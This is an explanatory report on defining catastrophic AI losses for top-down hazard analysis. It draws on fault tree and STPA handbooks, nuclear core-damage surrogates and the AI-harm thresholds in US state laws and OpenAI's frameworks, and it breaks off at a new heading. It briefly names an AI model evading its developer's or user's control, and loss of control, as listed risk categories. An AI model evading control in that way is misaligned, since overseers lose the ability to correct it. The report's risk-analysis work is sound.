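# Can catastrophic losses from AI be defined precisely enough for top-down hazard analysis?

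## What fault trees and STPA require of the loss they start from

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a system could do harm before an accident happens. In top-down methods, they start from an unwanted outcome, such as a burst tank or a crashed aircraft, and reason back to the conditions that could cause it, rather than supposing that one part has failed and tracing the effects forward, as in bottom-up methods. Fault tree analysis, a top-down method developed in American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s, breaks one unwanted event into combinations of smaller events. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer top-down method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, analysts examine how people, software and machines control one another, and which commands and gaps in information could lead to harm.

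Researchers have begun to apply both methods to artificial intelligence, where the outcomes of concern include mass deaths, people losing control of AI systems, and large-scale manipulation. Some of these are much harder to define than a burst tank. Every later step of a top-down analysis depends on how the loss is worded, because analysts who cannot tell whether an outcome has occurred cannot tell which conditions would be enough to cause it. How well a harm is defined has little to do with how likely or grave it is.

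### A pressure tank as a fault tree

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's manual on fault trees, gives the full circuit for a classic teaching example, a pump that fills a tank with fluid. An operator briefly presses a start switch, S1, and the pump takes 60 seconds to pressurize the empty tank. A pressure switch then opens and cuts power to a relay (an electrically operated switch) called K2, which stops the pump motor. As a backup, if the circuit has run continuously for 60 seconds, a timer opens and shuts everything down through a second relay, K1.

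The unwanted event at the head of a fault tree is the top event. Here it is "rupture of pressure tank after the start of pumping". The analyst asks for its immediate causes, and then for the immediate causes of those, never skipping a step. The tank may burst at normal pressure because of a defect in its wall, or it may burst because the pump has run too long. The pump runs too long if K2's contacts stick closed, or if K2 goes on receiving power. K2 goes on receiving power only if the pressure switch sticks closed *and* current still reaches that switch, which requires that S1, K1 or the timer has also stuck. Leaving out minor branches, the whole tree comes down to one line:

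Rupture = T or K2 or (S and (S1 or K1 or R))

T stands for a defective tank, S for a stuck pressure switch, R for a stuck timer relay, and K2, S1 and K1 for the parts of the same name, each stuck closed. Multiplying out the line gives five minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that suffice for a rupture: T alone, K2 alone, and S together with any one of S1, K1 or R. The K2 set shows that the timer, which looks like a backup for the whole circuit, offers no protection if K2's contacts weld together. To get a probability for the rupture, the analyst estimates one for each basic fault, multiplies within each combination and adds the results. This approximation works well when the probabilities are small.

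This algebra requires every variable to be either true or false, and analysts sometimes have to make it so by assumption. How much overpressure a steel wall can take is a matter of degree, but Stamatelatos and colleagues assume that if the pump runs for more than 60 seconds, the tank bursts with probability 1. This assumption, which they call the "No Miracles" rule, replaces a continuous physical quantity with a yes or a no.

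### The same tank in the four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018) mention a bursting tank in their STPA handbook only to illustrate the older habit of thinking in chains of events, in which moisture gets in, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall gives way, and fragments hit people or equipment. They do not apply STPA to the pumped tank, but its steps are easy to apply to it.

In the first step, the analysts define the purpose of the analysis. The tank's stakeholders name the losses they will not accept, such as loss of life or injury (L-1) and damage to equipment (L-2). The analysts then name a hazard, which is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Here the hazard is that the tank holds fluid above its rated pressure [L-1, L-2], with the losses it can lead to listed in brackets. The analysts then restate the hazard as a constraint that the pressure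 must stay below the rated limit.

In the second step, the analysts draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The operator starts the circuit, the circuit runs and stops the pump, and the pressure switch signals when the tank is full. Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw. In this case, it reveals that NASA's circuit has a start switch but no gauge showing the operator the pressure. In the third step, the analysts look for commands that could lead to a loss, such as a start command when the tank is already full. In the fourth, they ask what could lead someone to give that command.

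Suppose the pressure switch sticks closed and the timer stops the pump after 60 seconds, with the tank full. The operator, who has no gauge, assumes the stop was a glitch, resets the timer and presses S1 again. The tank bursts even though neither pump run lasted more than 60 seconds. The NASA tree does not include this route, because its overpressure branch covers only *continuous* running for more than 60 seconds. A careful fault tree analyst could add it, and Stamatelatos and colleagues leave a branch open for other conditions outside the tank's tolerance. STPA leads the analyst to it sooner because it starts from commands and information, whereas the tree starts from parts.

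Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many others, often involving software or no failed part. They are advocates of the method, and they cite workshop presentations for some of the evidence. Fault trees are also less crude than their claim suggests. Stamatelatos and colleagues count human and software errors among the faults a tree may contain, along with parts that work properly at the wrong moment, such as a drawbridge that opens because its attendant gave the command too early.

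### Choosing the event at the head of a tree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) warns that the analysis becomes unmanageable if the top event is too general and gives too narrow a view of the system if it is too specific. For the tank, "something goes wrong with the pumping" would require the analyst to trace every leak and late delivery, while "K2 sticks closed" would leave out the other four ways the tank can rupture.

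Their sample top events lie in between. They include a submarine failing catastrophically while submerged, a reactor's containment spray not coming on when demanded, a nuclear warhead giving its full yield prematurely, and a car not starting when the driver turns the key. These are teaching examples, since Vesely and colleagues wrote the manual as the text for a course that the Commission had run for staff and contractors since 1975. One example is a little loose: the crash of an airliner with the loss of "several hundred lives". A crash that killed 150 people would be a borderline case, meaning one where the definition gives no clear answer. This doesn't harm the analysis, because the causes of airliner crashes hardly change with the number of people on board. An unclear boundary is a problem for a fault tree when the cases on either side of it have different causes.

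A clearly defined top event can also be the wrong one. Stamatelatos and colleagues report "a surprising number of cases" in which the analyst defined the top event wrongly, without checking it with the person who had to make the decision. For a crewed rocket, loss of the vehicle, loss of the crew and loss of the mission are different top events and are likely to yield different trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend writing down what success requires and defining failure as not meeting those requirements. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, it has failed when two pumps do not start or do not keep running for that time.

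Both manuals advise engineers to analyse failure rather than success, partly because people agree more readily on what counts as failure. A buyer may want an aircraft that flies high, fast and far with a heavy load. The finished aircraft will trade some of these off against others, and people can argue for years over whether it is a success, but there is little to argue about if it crashes. Success also tends to come in degrees (range, output, usefulness), which a fault tree cannot easily represent. Partial failure raises the same problem. A valve that does not open is easy to model, but one that opens partway is harder because it can stop at any point between closed and open.

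Vesely and colleagues illustrate the range from success to total failure with a man driving to work. He wants to arrive at 8:30 and will accept 9:00. Worse outcomes are a flat tyre, a minor accident, a wrecked car with nobody hurt, and death. Where broken windscreen wipers fall on this scale depends on the rain. In effect, they advise working near the bad end, among the "catastrophic occurrences and complete failures" that fault tree analysis generally addresses. This advice helps much more with an AI catastrophe that happens suddenly, like a crash, than with one that develops over years.

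*Interim Reliability Evaluation Program Browns Ferry Team Fault Tree Guide* (Stewart, 1981) shows how engineers handle a vague word in a fault tree for a nuclear plant. The guide requires every event on the tree to be binary and does not allow "maybe" statements. Yet one of its own top events is "insufficient coolant flow through the reactor core when the reactor is generating heat", and Stewart considers this wording acceptable in most cases. "Insufficient" implies some value of flow below which the system has failed. Where the plant has several pumps, the analyst translates the word into a count, such as "less than two-pump coolant flow". The vague word can stay in the top event because engineers know how much coolant a hot reactor needs. Nuclear analysts rely on the same kind of knowledge when they use core damage in place of harm to the public.

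The manuals' best example of well-chosen top events is the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Its analysts drew only three fault trees, for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and fault launch. According to Vesely and colleagues, careful analysis of these three events covered the whole complex system. They offer no further evidence for this, and the result is partly due to the case, since the missile was a bounded piece of hardware with one owner and each of the three events either happens or does not. The list is also complete only for one purpose, because it omits failure to launch when ordered, which the Air Force would presumably have called a failure too.

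Failures left out of an analysis can be far more likely than the ones it counts. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with the system boundary, the line between what the analysis covers and the environment around it. Suppose that the events inside the boundary each have a probability of about 10⁻³, and the designers duplicate parts so that two independent failures must coincide. The calculated probability of system failure drops to 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. If an event outside the boundary can cause the same failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated. Absurd reliability figures such as 10⁻¹⁶ arise in this way, because the system will fail at a much higher rate from a cause that nobody considered.

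### Losses and hazards in STPA

Leveson and Thomas define a loss as something unacceptable to stakeholders that involves something they value. It may be death or injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information, or anything else the stakeholders find unacceptable. To identify the losses, analysts list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and restate each value as a loss. Management, regulators or customers may make the final decision. The stakeholders can also rank the losses, and the ranking applies throughout the analysis because analysts trace every later result back to one or more losses.

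The handbook advises that a loss should not mention an individual component or a specific cause such as "human error" or "brake failure". Leveson and Thomas explain the reason most fully for hazards, where the same rule applies. They argue that naming a component-level cause at the outset narrows the search, so analysts overlook less obvious causes. Someone who sets out to prevent "injury due to brake failure" will study brakes and miss the driver who never pressed the pedal because the dashboard showed the car in park. They also advise analysts to document their assumptions, including any losses they have deliberately excluded. Without such a record, a later reader cannot tell whether a missing loss was left out deliberately or by mistake.

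Hazards have to meet stricter conditions. A hazard is a state of the whole system that designers and operators can do something about, and that the system never needs to be in to do its job. "Aircraft in flight" can lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, but it is not a hazard because aircraft have to fly to do their job. The nuclear plant shows why Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses. Deaths are the loss and the release of radioactive material is the hazard, because engineers can control the release but not the wind or the distance to the nearest city, which determine whether the release kills anyone.

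The handbook also bars words like "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental" from hazards, as ambiguous or circular. The list of hazards is supposed to establish what "unsafe" means for this system, so a hazard such as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" adds nothing. An acceptable hazard names a condition, such as "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight". Leveson and Thomas say that analysts who began with the barred words struggled with the rest of the work and missed important cases. Two of the three Minuteman events would need rewriting under this rule, since one is "accidental" and another "inadvertent". Those words were clear enough for the missile analysts because a launch order either exists or does not, and an ignition without one is accidental by definition. "Unintended" is much harder to define for a system that no one commands step by step.

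A fault tree therefore needs a precise top event, or at least a translation like Stewart's directly beneath it, while STPA can start from a loss as general as "loss of life or injury to people" and leave the exact conditions to the hazards. This makes STPA easier to apply to harms that are hard to state, but not as easy as it may seem. "Loss of life" is general but not vague, because it covers many different accidents and people can establish who died in each.

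Leveson and Thomas include one vague loss among their examples, "loss of customer satisfaction". Four of their sample hazards lead to it, but all four also lead to loss of life and damage to a vehicle, so the analysis never depends on the vague loss alone. If it were the only loss, analysts would have trouble identifying hazards, because a hazard is a state that *will* lead to a loss in the worst case, and they could not check that for a loss nobody can recognise. The order of the steps thus leaves open how to classify a harm, and people who have applied STPA to AI disagree about whether losing control of a system is a loss or a hazard that leads to one.

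### Vague, ambiguous and contested wording

The wording of a loss can go wrong in three ways, each of which needs a different fix. The engineering manuals contain examples of all three, but not under these names.

A vague term has clear cases but no sharp boundary. "Insufficient flow" and "the valve is open" are vague, and a threshold fixes this if there is a good reason for the number. Stewart's pump count is defensible because it follows from what the reactor needs. An arbitrary threshold also gives a yes or a no, but it may separate cases that don't differ in any way that matters.

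An ambiguous term has several meanings, each of which may be precise. Stamatelatos and colleagues identify three ways a doorbell can fail as a system: it does not ring when someone pushes the button, it rings when nobody has pushed it, or it does not stop when the button is released. "Doorbell failure" could mean any of these. A threshold cannot settle which one is meant, because the meanings are not points on a scale. The analyst has to choose one or draw a fault tree for each.

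Contested terms are harder to handle, because people can agree on the facts and on what a term means but still disagree about whether it applies, since they value different things. In the manuals' example, buyers disagree about whether an aircraft is a success because one cares about range and another about load, and no measurement of the aircraft will settle it. Fault tree analysts mostly avoid the problem by choosing events that everyone deplores. STPA can accommodate more disagreement, since any stakeholder's unacceptable loss can go on the list. This works until one party's loss is another's aim, when the constraint that protects the first party obstructs the second. Someone then has to decide whose losses count, and no analytical method can make that decision.

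One word can have all three faults, and "manipulation" may be an example. Separating them is still useful, if only to avoid proposing a threshold when the disagreement is about values.

### Four tests for a stated loss

The rules above lead to four questions to ask about any proposed wording. The engineering comes from the handbooks, but the grouping and names are original to this report.

- Verdict test: do informed observers with the same facts agree on whether the loss occurred?
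- Date test: can they say when it occurred?
- Cause test: is the wording free of any named component or cause, so that it does not prejudge the analysis?
- Scope test: does the wording say whose loss it is, and within what system boundary?

The verdict test follows from the binary logic of the tree and from the manuals' remark that people agree on failure more readily than on success. The test is limited to informed observers because disagreement from missing evidence does not mean the wording is flawed. Investigators may spend a year finding out whether a tank burst or someone cut it open, but "rupture" is still a good term.

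The date test is somewhat stricter than its sources. Stamatelatos and colleagues insist that a fault statement give both a "what" and a "when", but their "when" is mainly a condition, such as "when power is applied", and need not be a date. An actual time matters because causes come before effects, and the order of events can decide the outcome. They describe a system with a main unit, a spare, and a switch that brings in the spare. If the switch breaks after the main unit has failed, the spare is already running and the system keeps working. If the switch breaks first, the system fails when the main unit does. An analyst who cannot place the loss in time cannot work out such sequences or tell which safeguards could still have acted.

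The cause test comes from Leveson and Thomas, and fault trees do not always follow it. The top event "No spray from the containment spray system" names a component, which is appropriate because that tree is one part of a larger study of the plant. The test is sound for a loss that starts a whole analysis, but it needs one qualification for AI. Leveson and Thomas include the system's name in every hazard, so a hazard may name the AI system under study, but it should not name the part that failed or how the harm came about. A loss need not name even the system, since a death is the same loss whatever caused it.

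The scope test combines STPA's stakeholders with the fault tree's boundaries. It needs the stakeholders to establish whose objection makes the outcome a loss, and the boundary because a result may otherwise be reassuring only because the analysis left out the dangerous part.

Even the tank example does not pass every test. "Rupture of pressure tank after the start of pumping" does well on the verdict test, except for the occasional hairline crack that leaks fluid, and very well on the date test. But it names a single component, so an analyst of the whole plant would want something broader. It also doesn't specify who is harmed, and Stamatelatos and colleagues state separately that they exclude most plumbing and wiring failures. "Loss of life or injury to people", by contrast, names no cause. A death is easy to identify and date, but "injury" could include bruises and ringing ears. "People"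 could mean the operators, the neighbours or everyone downwind, so the analysts have to say which.

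## Core damage: how nuclear risk assessment made public harm measurable

American nuclear regulators have had to specify whose risk they are limiting and how much is too much. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set two safety goals in a policy statement. Nuclear plants should pose "no significant additional risk to life and health" to individual members of the public. Their risk to society as a whole should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to the other risks people face.

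Neither goal could serve as a top event. "Significant" has no defined threshold, and doctors generally cannot tell whether radiation caused a particular cancer, which may appear decades after the accident. Reactor risk analysts therefore calculate the frequency of core damage, which happens inside the plant, and use it as a surrogate event. A surrogate event is a measurable event that stands in for a loss because a tested model links the two.

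### What counts as core damage

The fuel in a typical reactor sits inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, and water flowing past them carries the heat away. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If the water boils off and isn't replaced, the cladding heats up until it reacts rapidly with the surrounding steam, which releases more heat. Eventually the fuel breaks down or melts, and radioactive material escapes into the reactor vessel and then the containment building.

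American analysts take their definition of core damage from a consensus standard for reactor risk models, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) first issued in 2002. Roughly, core damage has occurred when the core is no longer covered by water and has heated to the point where analysts expect prolonged oxidation and severe damage to a large part of the fuel, enough to threaten health off the site if the radioactive material escaped from containment. ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) differs little from the 2022 edition, which substantially revised the standard. Regulators have moved more slowly, and NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) still endorsed the 2009 edition, with some exceptions.

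"Prolonged", "severe" and "a large part" are vague, like "insufficient" in Stewart's guide to fault trees, and analysts likewise translate them into a quantity. A common choice is the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature at any point on the tubes, with a limit of 2,200 °F (1,478 K). NRC researchers describe this temperature as a "core damage surrogate", and core damage is itself a surrogate for harm to public health.

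Suppose a pipe breaks in a plant with three emergency pumps. The analysts simulate the accident with only one pump running, perhaps with MELCOR, a computer code the NRC uses for severe accidents. If the hottest cladding stays below 2,200 °F, one pump is enough, and the fault tree for emergency cooling starts from "no pump delivers water". If the temperature goes over the limit, the plant needs at least two pumps, and the tree starts from "fewer than two pumps deliver water". The same simulations show how much time operators have to open a valve or start a backup.

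Any temperature limit creates borderline cases, since cladding at 2,190 °F is hardly different from cladding at 2,210 °F. Researchers know this, and one NRC report examines whether the usual criteria err on the safe side. A set of NRC slides raises the questions of what the end state of such a model represents and how it relates to core damage. The slides also note a lack of recent systematic work on how much the result varies when analysts specify the same accident sequence slightly differently. But the borderline cases don't matter much, because the reaction between cladding and steam speeds up as the metal gets hotter, so an uncooled core is unlikely to settle near the limit.

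Operators can also tell roughly when core damage occurs. They cannot measure the temperature of every fuel tube, but they can track the water level and the temperature of the coolant leaving the core. These readings provide warning before any release, while operators can still restore cooling or protect the containment and public officials can still evacuate people.

### From the safety goals to two frequencies

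The 1986 statement also includes two quantitative health objectives, which put numbers on its goals. For an average person living within a mile of the plant boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. At American death rates, these limits come to 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for prompt death (one in two million) and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year for cancer (one in 500,000).

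These figures are still hard to relate to individual pumps and valves, so analysts use two events closer to the reactor, core damage and a large early release. In a large early release, a large amount of radioactive material escapes containment before people nearby have had time to get away. The NRC's guidance on changes to plant licences uses guideline values of 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release. A plant at both values would have a core damage accident about once in 10,000 years of operation, and one in ten of those accidents would lead to a large early release.

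Simple division shows what has to be true for these values to protect the public as the health objectives require:

Prompt death: 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 1 in 20

Fatal cancer: 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 1 in 50

A plant at the guideline values therefore meets the objectives if a large early release would kill, on average, no more than one in twenty of the people within a mile, and if a core damage accident would give fatal cancer to no more than one in fifty of the people within ten miles. The first condition ignores any prompt deaths from smaller or later releases. Engineers can check both conditions by modelling containment, weather, evacuation and dose. NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) assessed five American plants, estimating both the frequency of core damage and how the containment would perform in a severe accident. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, reports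 that the surrogate values leave some margin to the safety goals.

The evidence is better for some links in this chain than for others. Engineers can heat cladding in a laboratory, but there have been far too few core damage accidents to confirm that a particular plant's core damage frequency is 10⁻⁴ rather than 10⁻⁵. After Fukushima, some people asked whether records of real accidents made the models unnecessary, and Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote a report for the NRC partly to answer them. The objection casts some doubt on the absolute frequencies, but less on the use of core damage as an event, because a melted core is dangerous however often cores melt.

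Regulators have also disagreed about whether core damage should remain a stand-in for public harm. In 1998 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, recommended making core damage frequency a fundamental safety goal, with a value of 10⁻⁴. According to NRC (2000), the record of a Commission vote, the case for such a change was that the existing goals covered life and health but not the prevention of core damage. The choice affects how to judge an accident that wrecks the core but stays inside containment, as Three Mile Island largely did in 1979. Such an accident is a near miss if core damage matters only because of public harm, but a failure if preventing core damage is a goal in itself. In 2014 the staff were still citing the 1986 statement as the source of the reactor safety goals.

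### Land, homes and livelihoods after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The accident caused few if any prompt radiation deaths among the public, but it contaminated a large area of land and forced many people from their homes. Neither loss appears in the health objectives.

A plant could meet the surrogates and still pose a large risk of this kind, for two reasons. First, one surrogate counts only "early" releases, which reach people before they leave. A release two days later, after an evacuation, may kill few people but contaminate just as much farmland. Second, the core damage guideline has no such restriction, but its value only has to keep cancer risk within the objective. That value may also be low enough to protect land, but nobody derived it from a limit on land contamination.

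Analysts also have to decide when to stop following an accident. They used 24 hours in the 1990 study of five plants, 48 hours for most accident sequences in a 2012 study, and 72 hours in later work for a rule on containment. NRC staff acknowledged in *Regulatory Gap Analysis of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cost-Benefit Regulations* (2014) that the cut-off may change the size of the calculated release, and therefore its consequences.

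A press report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Addressing a Gap in Nuclear Regulation* credits Gregory Jaczko, a former NRC chairman, with first raising the question of a gap in the rules, in early 2012. According to the report, commission staff and outside experts argued at a hearing that September for going beyond direct health effects. The staff were more cautious in writing. In NRC's *Consideration of Economic Consequences Within the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Framework* (2012), they conceded that the safety goals do not expressly require plants to minimise off-site land contamination or property damage, but concluded that the framework was sound. An industry speaker at the hearing agreed, according to the transcript (NRC, 2012).

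The NRC's staff gave the commissioners three options: keep the current approach, update the guidance on costs and benefits in a more coordinated way, or explore changing the framework itself. Changing the framework could mean, for example, issuing a policy statement on property damage modelled on the safety goals, or a rule that treated a large reduction in economic harm as a reason to require safety improvements at existing plants. The staff recommended updating the guidance. They estimated that exploring a new framework would take five to seven extra staff a year, and said it might create regulatory uncertainty.

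Their main argument was that preventing core damage protects land as well as people. An NRC task force had made the same point in 2011, noting that without a release from a core damage accident there would be no significant land contamination. Harm to people and contamination of land share most of their causes, so analysts have good reason to keep studying core damage. But a frequency of core damage that is acceptable when the expected harm is a slight rise in cancer may be unacceptable when the harm includes an abandoned town.

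The Advisory Committee sided with the broader option. In its letter (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2012), it noted that even the earliest risk studies had shown that land contamination and economic loss could be important, and that regulators had given them less attention because they put health first. The committee explained that when considering whether to require an improvement at an existing plant, the NRC counts the economic benefits only if the improvement first offers a "substantial increase" in protection to public health and safety or to national security. For power reactors, the staff use the safety goals to screen for this. A filter that would protect a great deal of land but save very few lives could therefore fail the screen before anyone counted the benefit of protecting the land.

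Three members dissented, including the committee's chairman, J. Sam Armijo, who signed the letter. They worried that the exploration would gather momentum, give land the same weight as health, and divert staff from safety work. They also pointed out that Congress had addressed economic loss through compensation law and that plant owners carry insurance. Those arrangements determine who pays after an accident, but they don't set an acceptable frequency for accidents.

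The commissioners approved the staff's recommendation on 20 March 2013. According to later NRC slides, they considered the existing approach to land contamination sound. In 2014 the staff reported that no new rule was necessary because no regulation prevented them from doing adequate cost-benefit analyses. Land and property stayed in the cost-benefit calculations but had no safety goal of their own.

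Until 1995, NRC analysts used radiation dose to people as a proxy for off-site property damage as well as harm to health. They valued each avoided person-rem (one rem of dose to one person) at $1,000 and assumed that this sum covered both. The NRC then raised the value to $2,000 and excluded property damage, so analysts had to estimate those losses separately.

Core damage can also miss a source of radiation. Plants store used fuel in pools of water, and a pool may hold many cores' worth. According to an NRC commissioner's vote sheet, a pool that lost its water and caught fire could, in theory, release more long-lived radioactivity over greater distances than a reactor accident would. Such a fire would not be core damage, the event that the main risk models count. The staff had found the risk from pools to be below the health objectives, but the commissioner cited the "extraordinarily high"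 costs of land contamination at Fukushima.

### When one event can stand in for another

The strengths and omissions of core damage suggest five conditions that any surrogate event should meet:

- Recognition: informed observers can tell from the evidence that the event has occurred, and when.
- Coverage: nearly every known route to the loss passes through the event, and the analysts list the routes that do not.
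- Link: a model estimates how often the event leads to the loss, and people have tested that model on systems like the one under study.
- Calibration: the analysts derive the acceptable frequency of the event from an acceptable level of the loss, with a margin for error.
- Remainder: the analysts name the losses that the event leaves out, and someone assesses them separately.

The recognition criterion applies the verdict and date tests to the surrogate as well as to the loss. A surrogate is meant to be easier to recognise than the loss, so one that fails these tests has no advantage over it.

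The link between a surrogate measure and public harm is the hardest condition to meet for a new technology, and nuclear engineers do not assume that it transfers even between reactors. The NRC's 2020 guide covers only light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water. Engineers wrote a separate standard for other designs, which the NRC endorsed on a trial basis in 2022. In *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, sought agreement on a risk metric that would apply across technologies. AI companies use capability thresholds as surrogates for catastrophic harm, and these also need a demonstrated link to that harm, but they have been tested far less.

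A link that holds for accidents may also fail against an attacker, who might deliberately look for a way to cause harm without triggering the event that analysts have chosen to watch. The NRC staff left sabotage out of their 2012 paper, and in 2014 they explained that the agency does not quantify the benefits of security measures because the frequency and consequences of attacks are so uncertain.

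Regulators have to repeat the calibration for each kind of loss. If the NRC wanted to use core damage as a proxy for lost land as well as lost lives, it would need to decide how much contaminated land is tolerable, and how often, before it could say whether 10⁻⁴ is low enough. The Advisory Committee suggested that a revised framework might include a risk goal for contaminated land and water, which would have given engineers a figure to work back from.

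## Deaths and dollars: catastrophic harm in law and company safety frameworks

Three American states have passed laws that quantify catastrophic harm from AI in deaths and property damage. California came first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. New York then amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match. Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

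### The numbers and the wording around them

The laws apply to "frontier" models, general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315, has the same numbers and list, as does the amended New York act.

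OpenAI has used two scales of harm. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The April 2025 revision replaced "many individuals" with "thousands" and called harm at this level "severe harm". OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law and European rules, and uses figures close to California's.

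| | Three state laws | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm | Systemic risk |
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Thousands dead or gravely injured | More than 50 dead (one example within a wider definition) |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | $1 billion in property damage or losses (also an example) |
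| Causal wording | The developer's work on the model will "materially contribute" | None in the definition | The model will "materially contribute" |
| Single incident? | Yes | No such rule | Yes |
| Listed conduct | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of the developer or user | None in the definition | Four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
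| Exclusions | Information already public elsewhere; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | None in the definition | None in the definition |

An attack that killed 300 people would pass the legal threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's "severe harm". OpenAI's financial threshold is at least 200 times the legal one. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the company works with both thresholds.

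Later legislation has not changed the state definitions. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two Californian laws of September 2026 on who may audit AI systems and how. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which Congress had not passed by December. Its definition has similar numbers and adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill would let stricter state laws stand, according to Trahan's latest summary as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

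### What the numbers settle

A death count is about as clear as any definition of harm can be, and it is easy to date. If some victims of a poisoning die weeks later, the total may pass 50 long after the incident, but investigators can date both the incident and the point at which the total passed 50. "Serious injury" is less precise, and the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* do not include it.

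Property losses are harder to count. New York's definition includes intangible property but excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares. A theft of $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency by a model working unsupervised would pass the threshold, but a $1.2 billion fall in a carmaker's share value after the model attacked its computers would not. The carmaker's lost sales are a borderline case, since income that a company never earned is not obviously property. OpenAI's "economic damage" presumably covers lost sales, but the total then depends on how many of the later consequences the estimator includes, much as the size of a radioactive release depends on the period analysts choose.

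The laws clearly count losses to anyone, but they exclude smaller models and lawful activity of the federal government. Deaths from a lawful military operation that used a frontier model would therefore not count. An analyst who used the legal definition would need to record these exclusions.

The state definitions do worst on the cause test. Suppose a hospital group uses a frontier model to recommend drug doses, doctors approve each one, and an error in the model's arithmetic kills 60 patients before anyone notices. Because the case involves no weapon, cyberattack, unsupervised crime or evasion of control, it falls outside "catastrophic risk". Listing causes made sense for lawmakers, who were telling developers which dangers to look for. But a hazard analysis is meant to find the causes of a loss, and the same list would rule out some of them before the search began.

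This is easy to fix by defining the loss as "more than 50 people killed or seriously injured" and moving the listed conduct down a level, to the first branches of the tree. Analysts can then look for causes the branches leave out, such as the hospital, and add them. Separating the loss from its causes also allows the list of causes to change while the loss stays the same, as happened when the sponsors of the proposed federal definition added cyber weapons.

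### When a model has "materially contributed"

Suppose a group that includes a trained chemist kills 60 people with a poison, and the police find that its members had asked a frontier model for help. Whether the model's help was material depends partly on what the group would have done without it, which nobody observed.

A fault tree suggests one way to decide whether the model's help was material. If only one minimal cut set occurred, removing any event in it would have prevented the loss, so by this test the help was material if it was in that set. The method fails when two cut sets occur together. If the model and the chemist each supplied everything the group needed to know, removing either would not have prevented the attack, and the method oddly implies that neither contributed. It also doesn't work well for help that brought the attack forward by a year, or raised its chance of success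 from one in ten to one in two.

New York's legislators had earlier proposed a stricter causal test. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The poisoning would probably have failed this test even if the model's help had been decisive, since mass murder is not a probable consequence of selling a product to millions of people. "Materially contribute" can cover such rare events but leaves more room for argument about each one.

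The exclusion for public information settles part of that argument, because it applies only if the information is available in a "substantially similar form" from something other than a foundation model, the broad class that includes frontier models. A developer can therefore cite a library book as the public source, but not a rival's chatbot. A model that assembled a hundred public facts into a working plan would still be a borderline case, because only the individual facts were public. The New York act also lets developers argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible, as they surely would after a disaster.

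Analysts can avoid most of the problem of attribution, which decides who must report and who may be liable. A fault tree needs only the deaths as its top event, with the model's part in them placed lower down and given its own probability. The analysis still needs some link to AI, or it would cover every large air crash. A weaker condition is enough, such as "in an event in which a frontier model's output or actions played a part". Investigators could usually check that from records, without deciding how much the model's part mattered.

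### Forty-nine deaths, and ten times thirty

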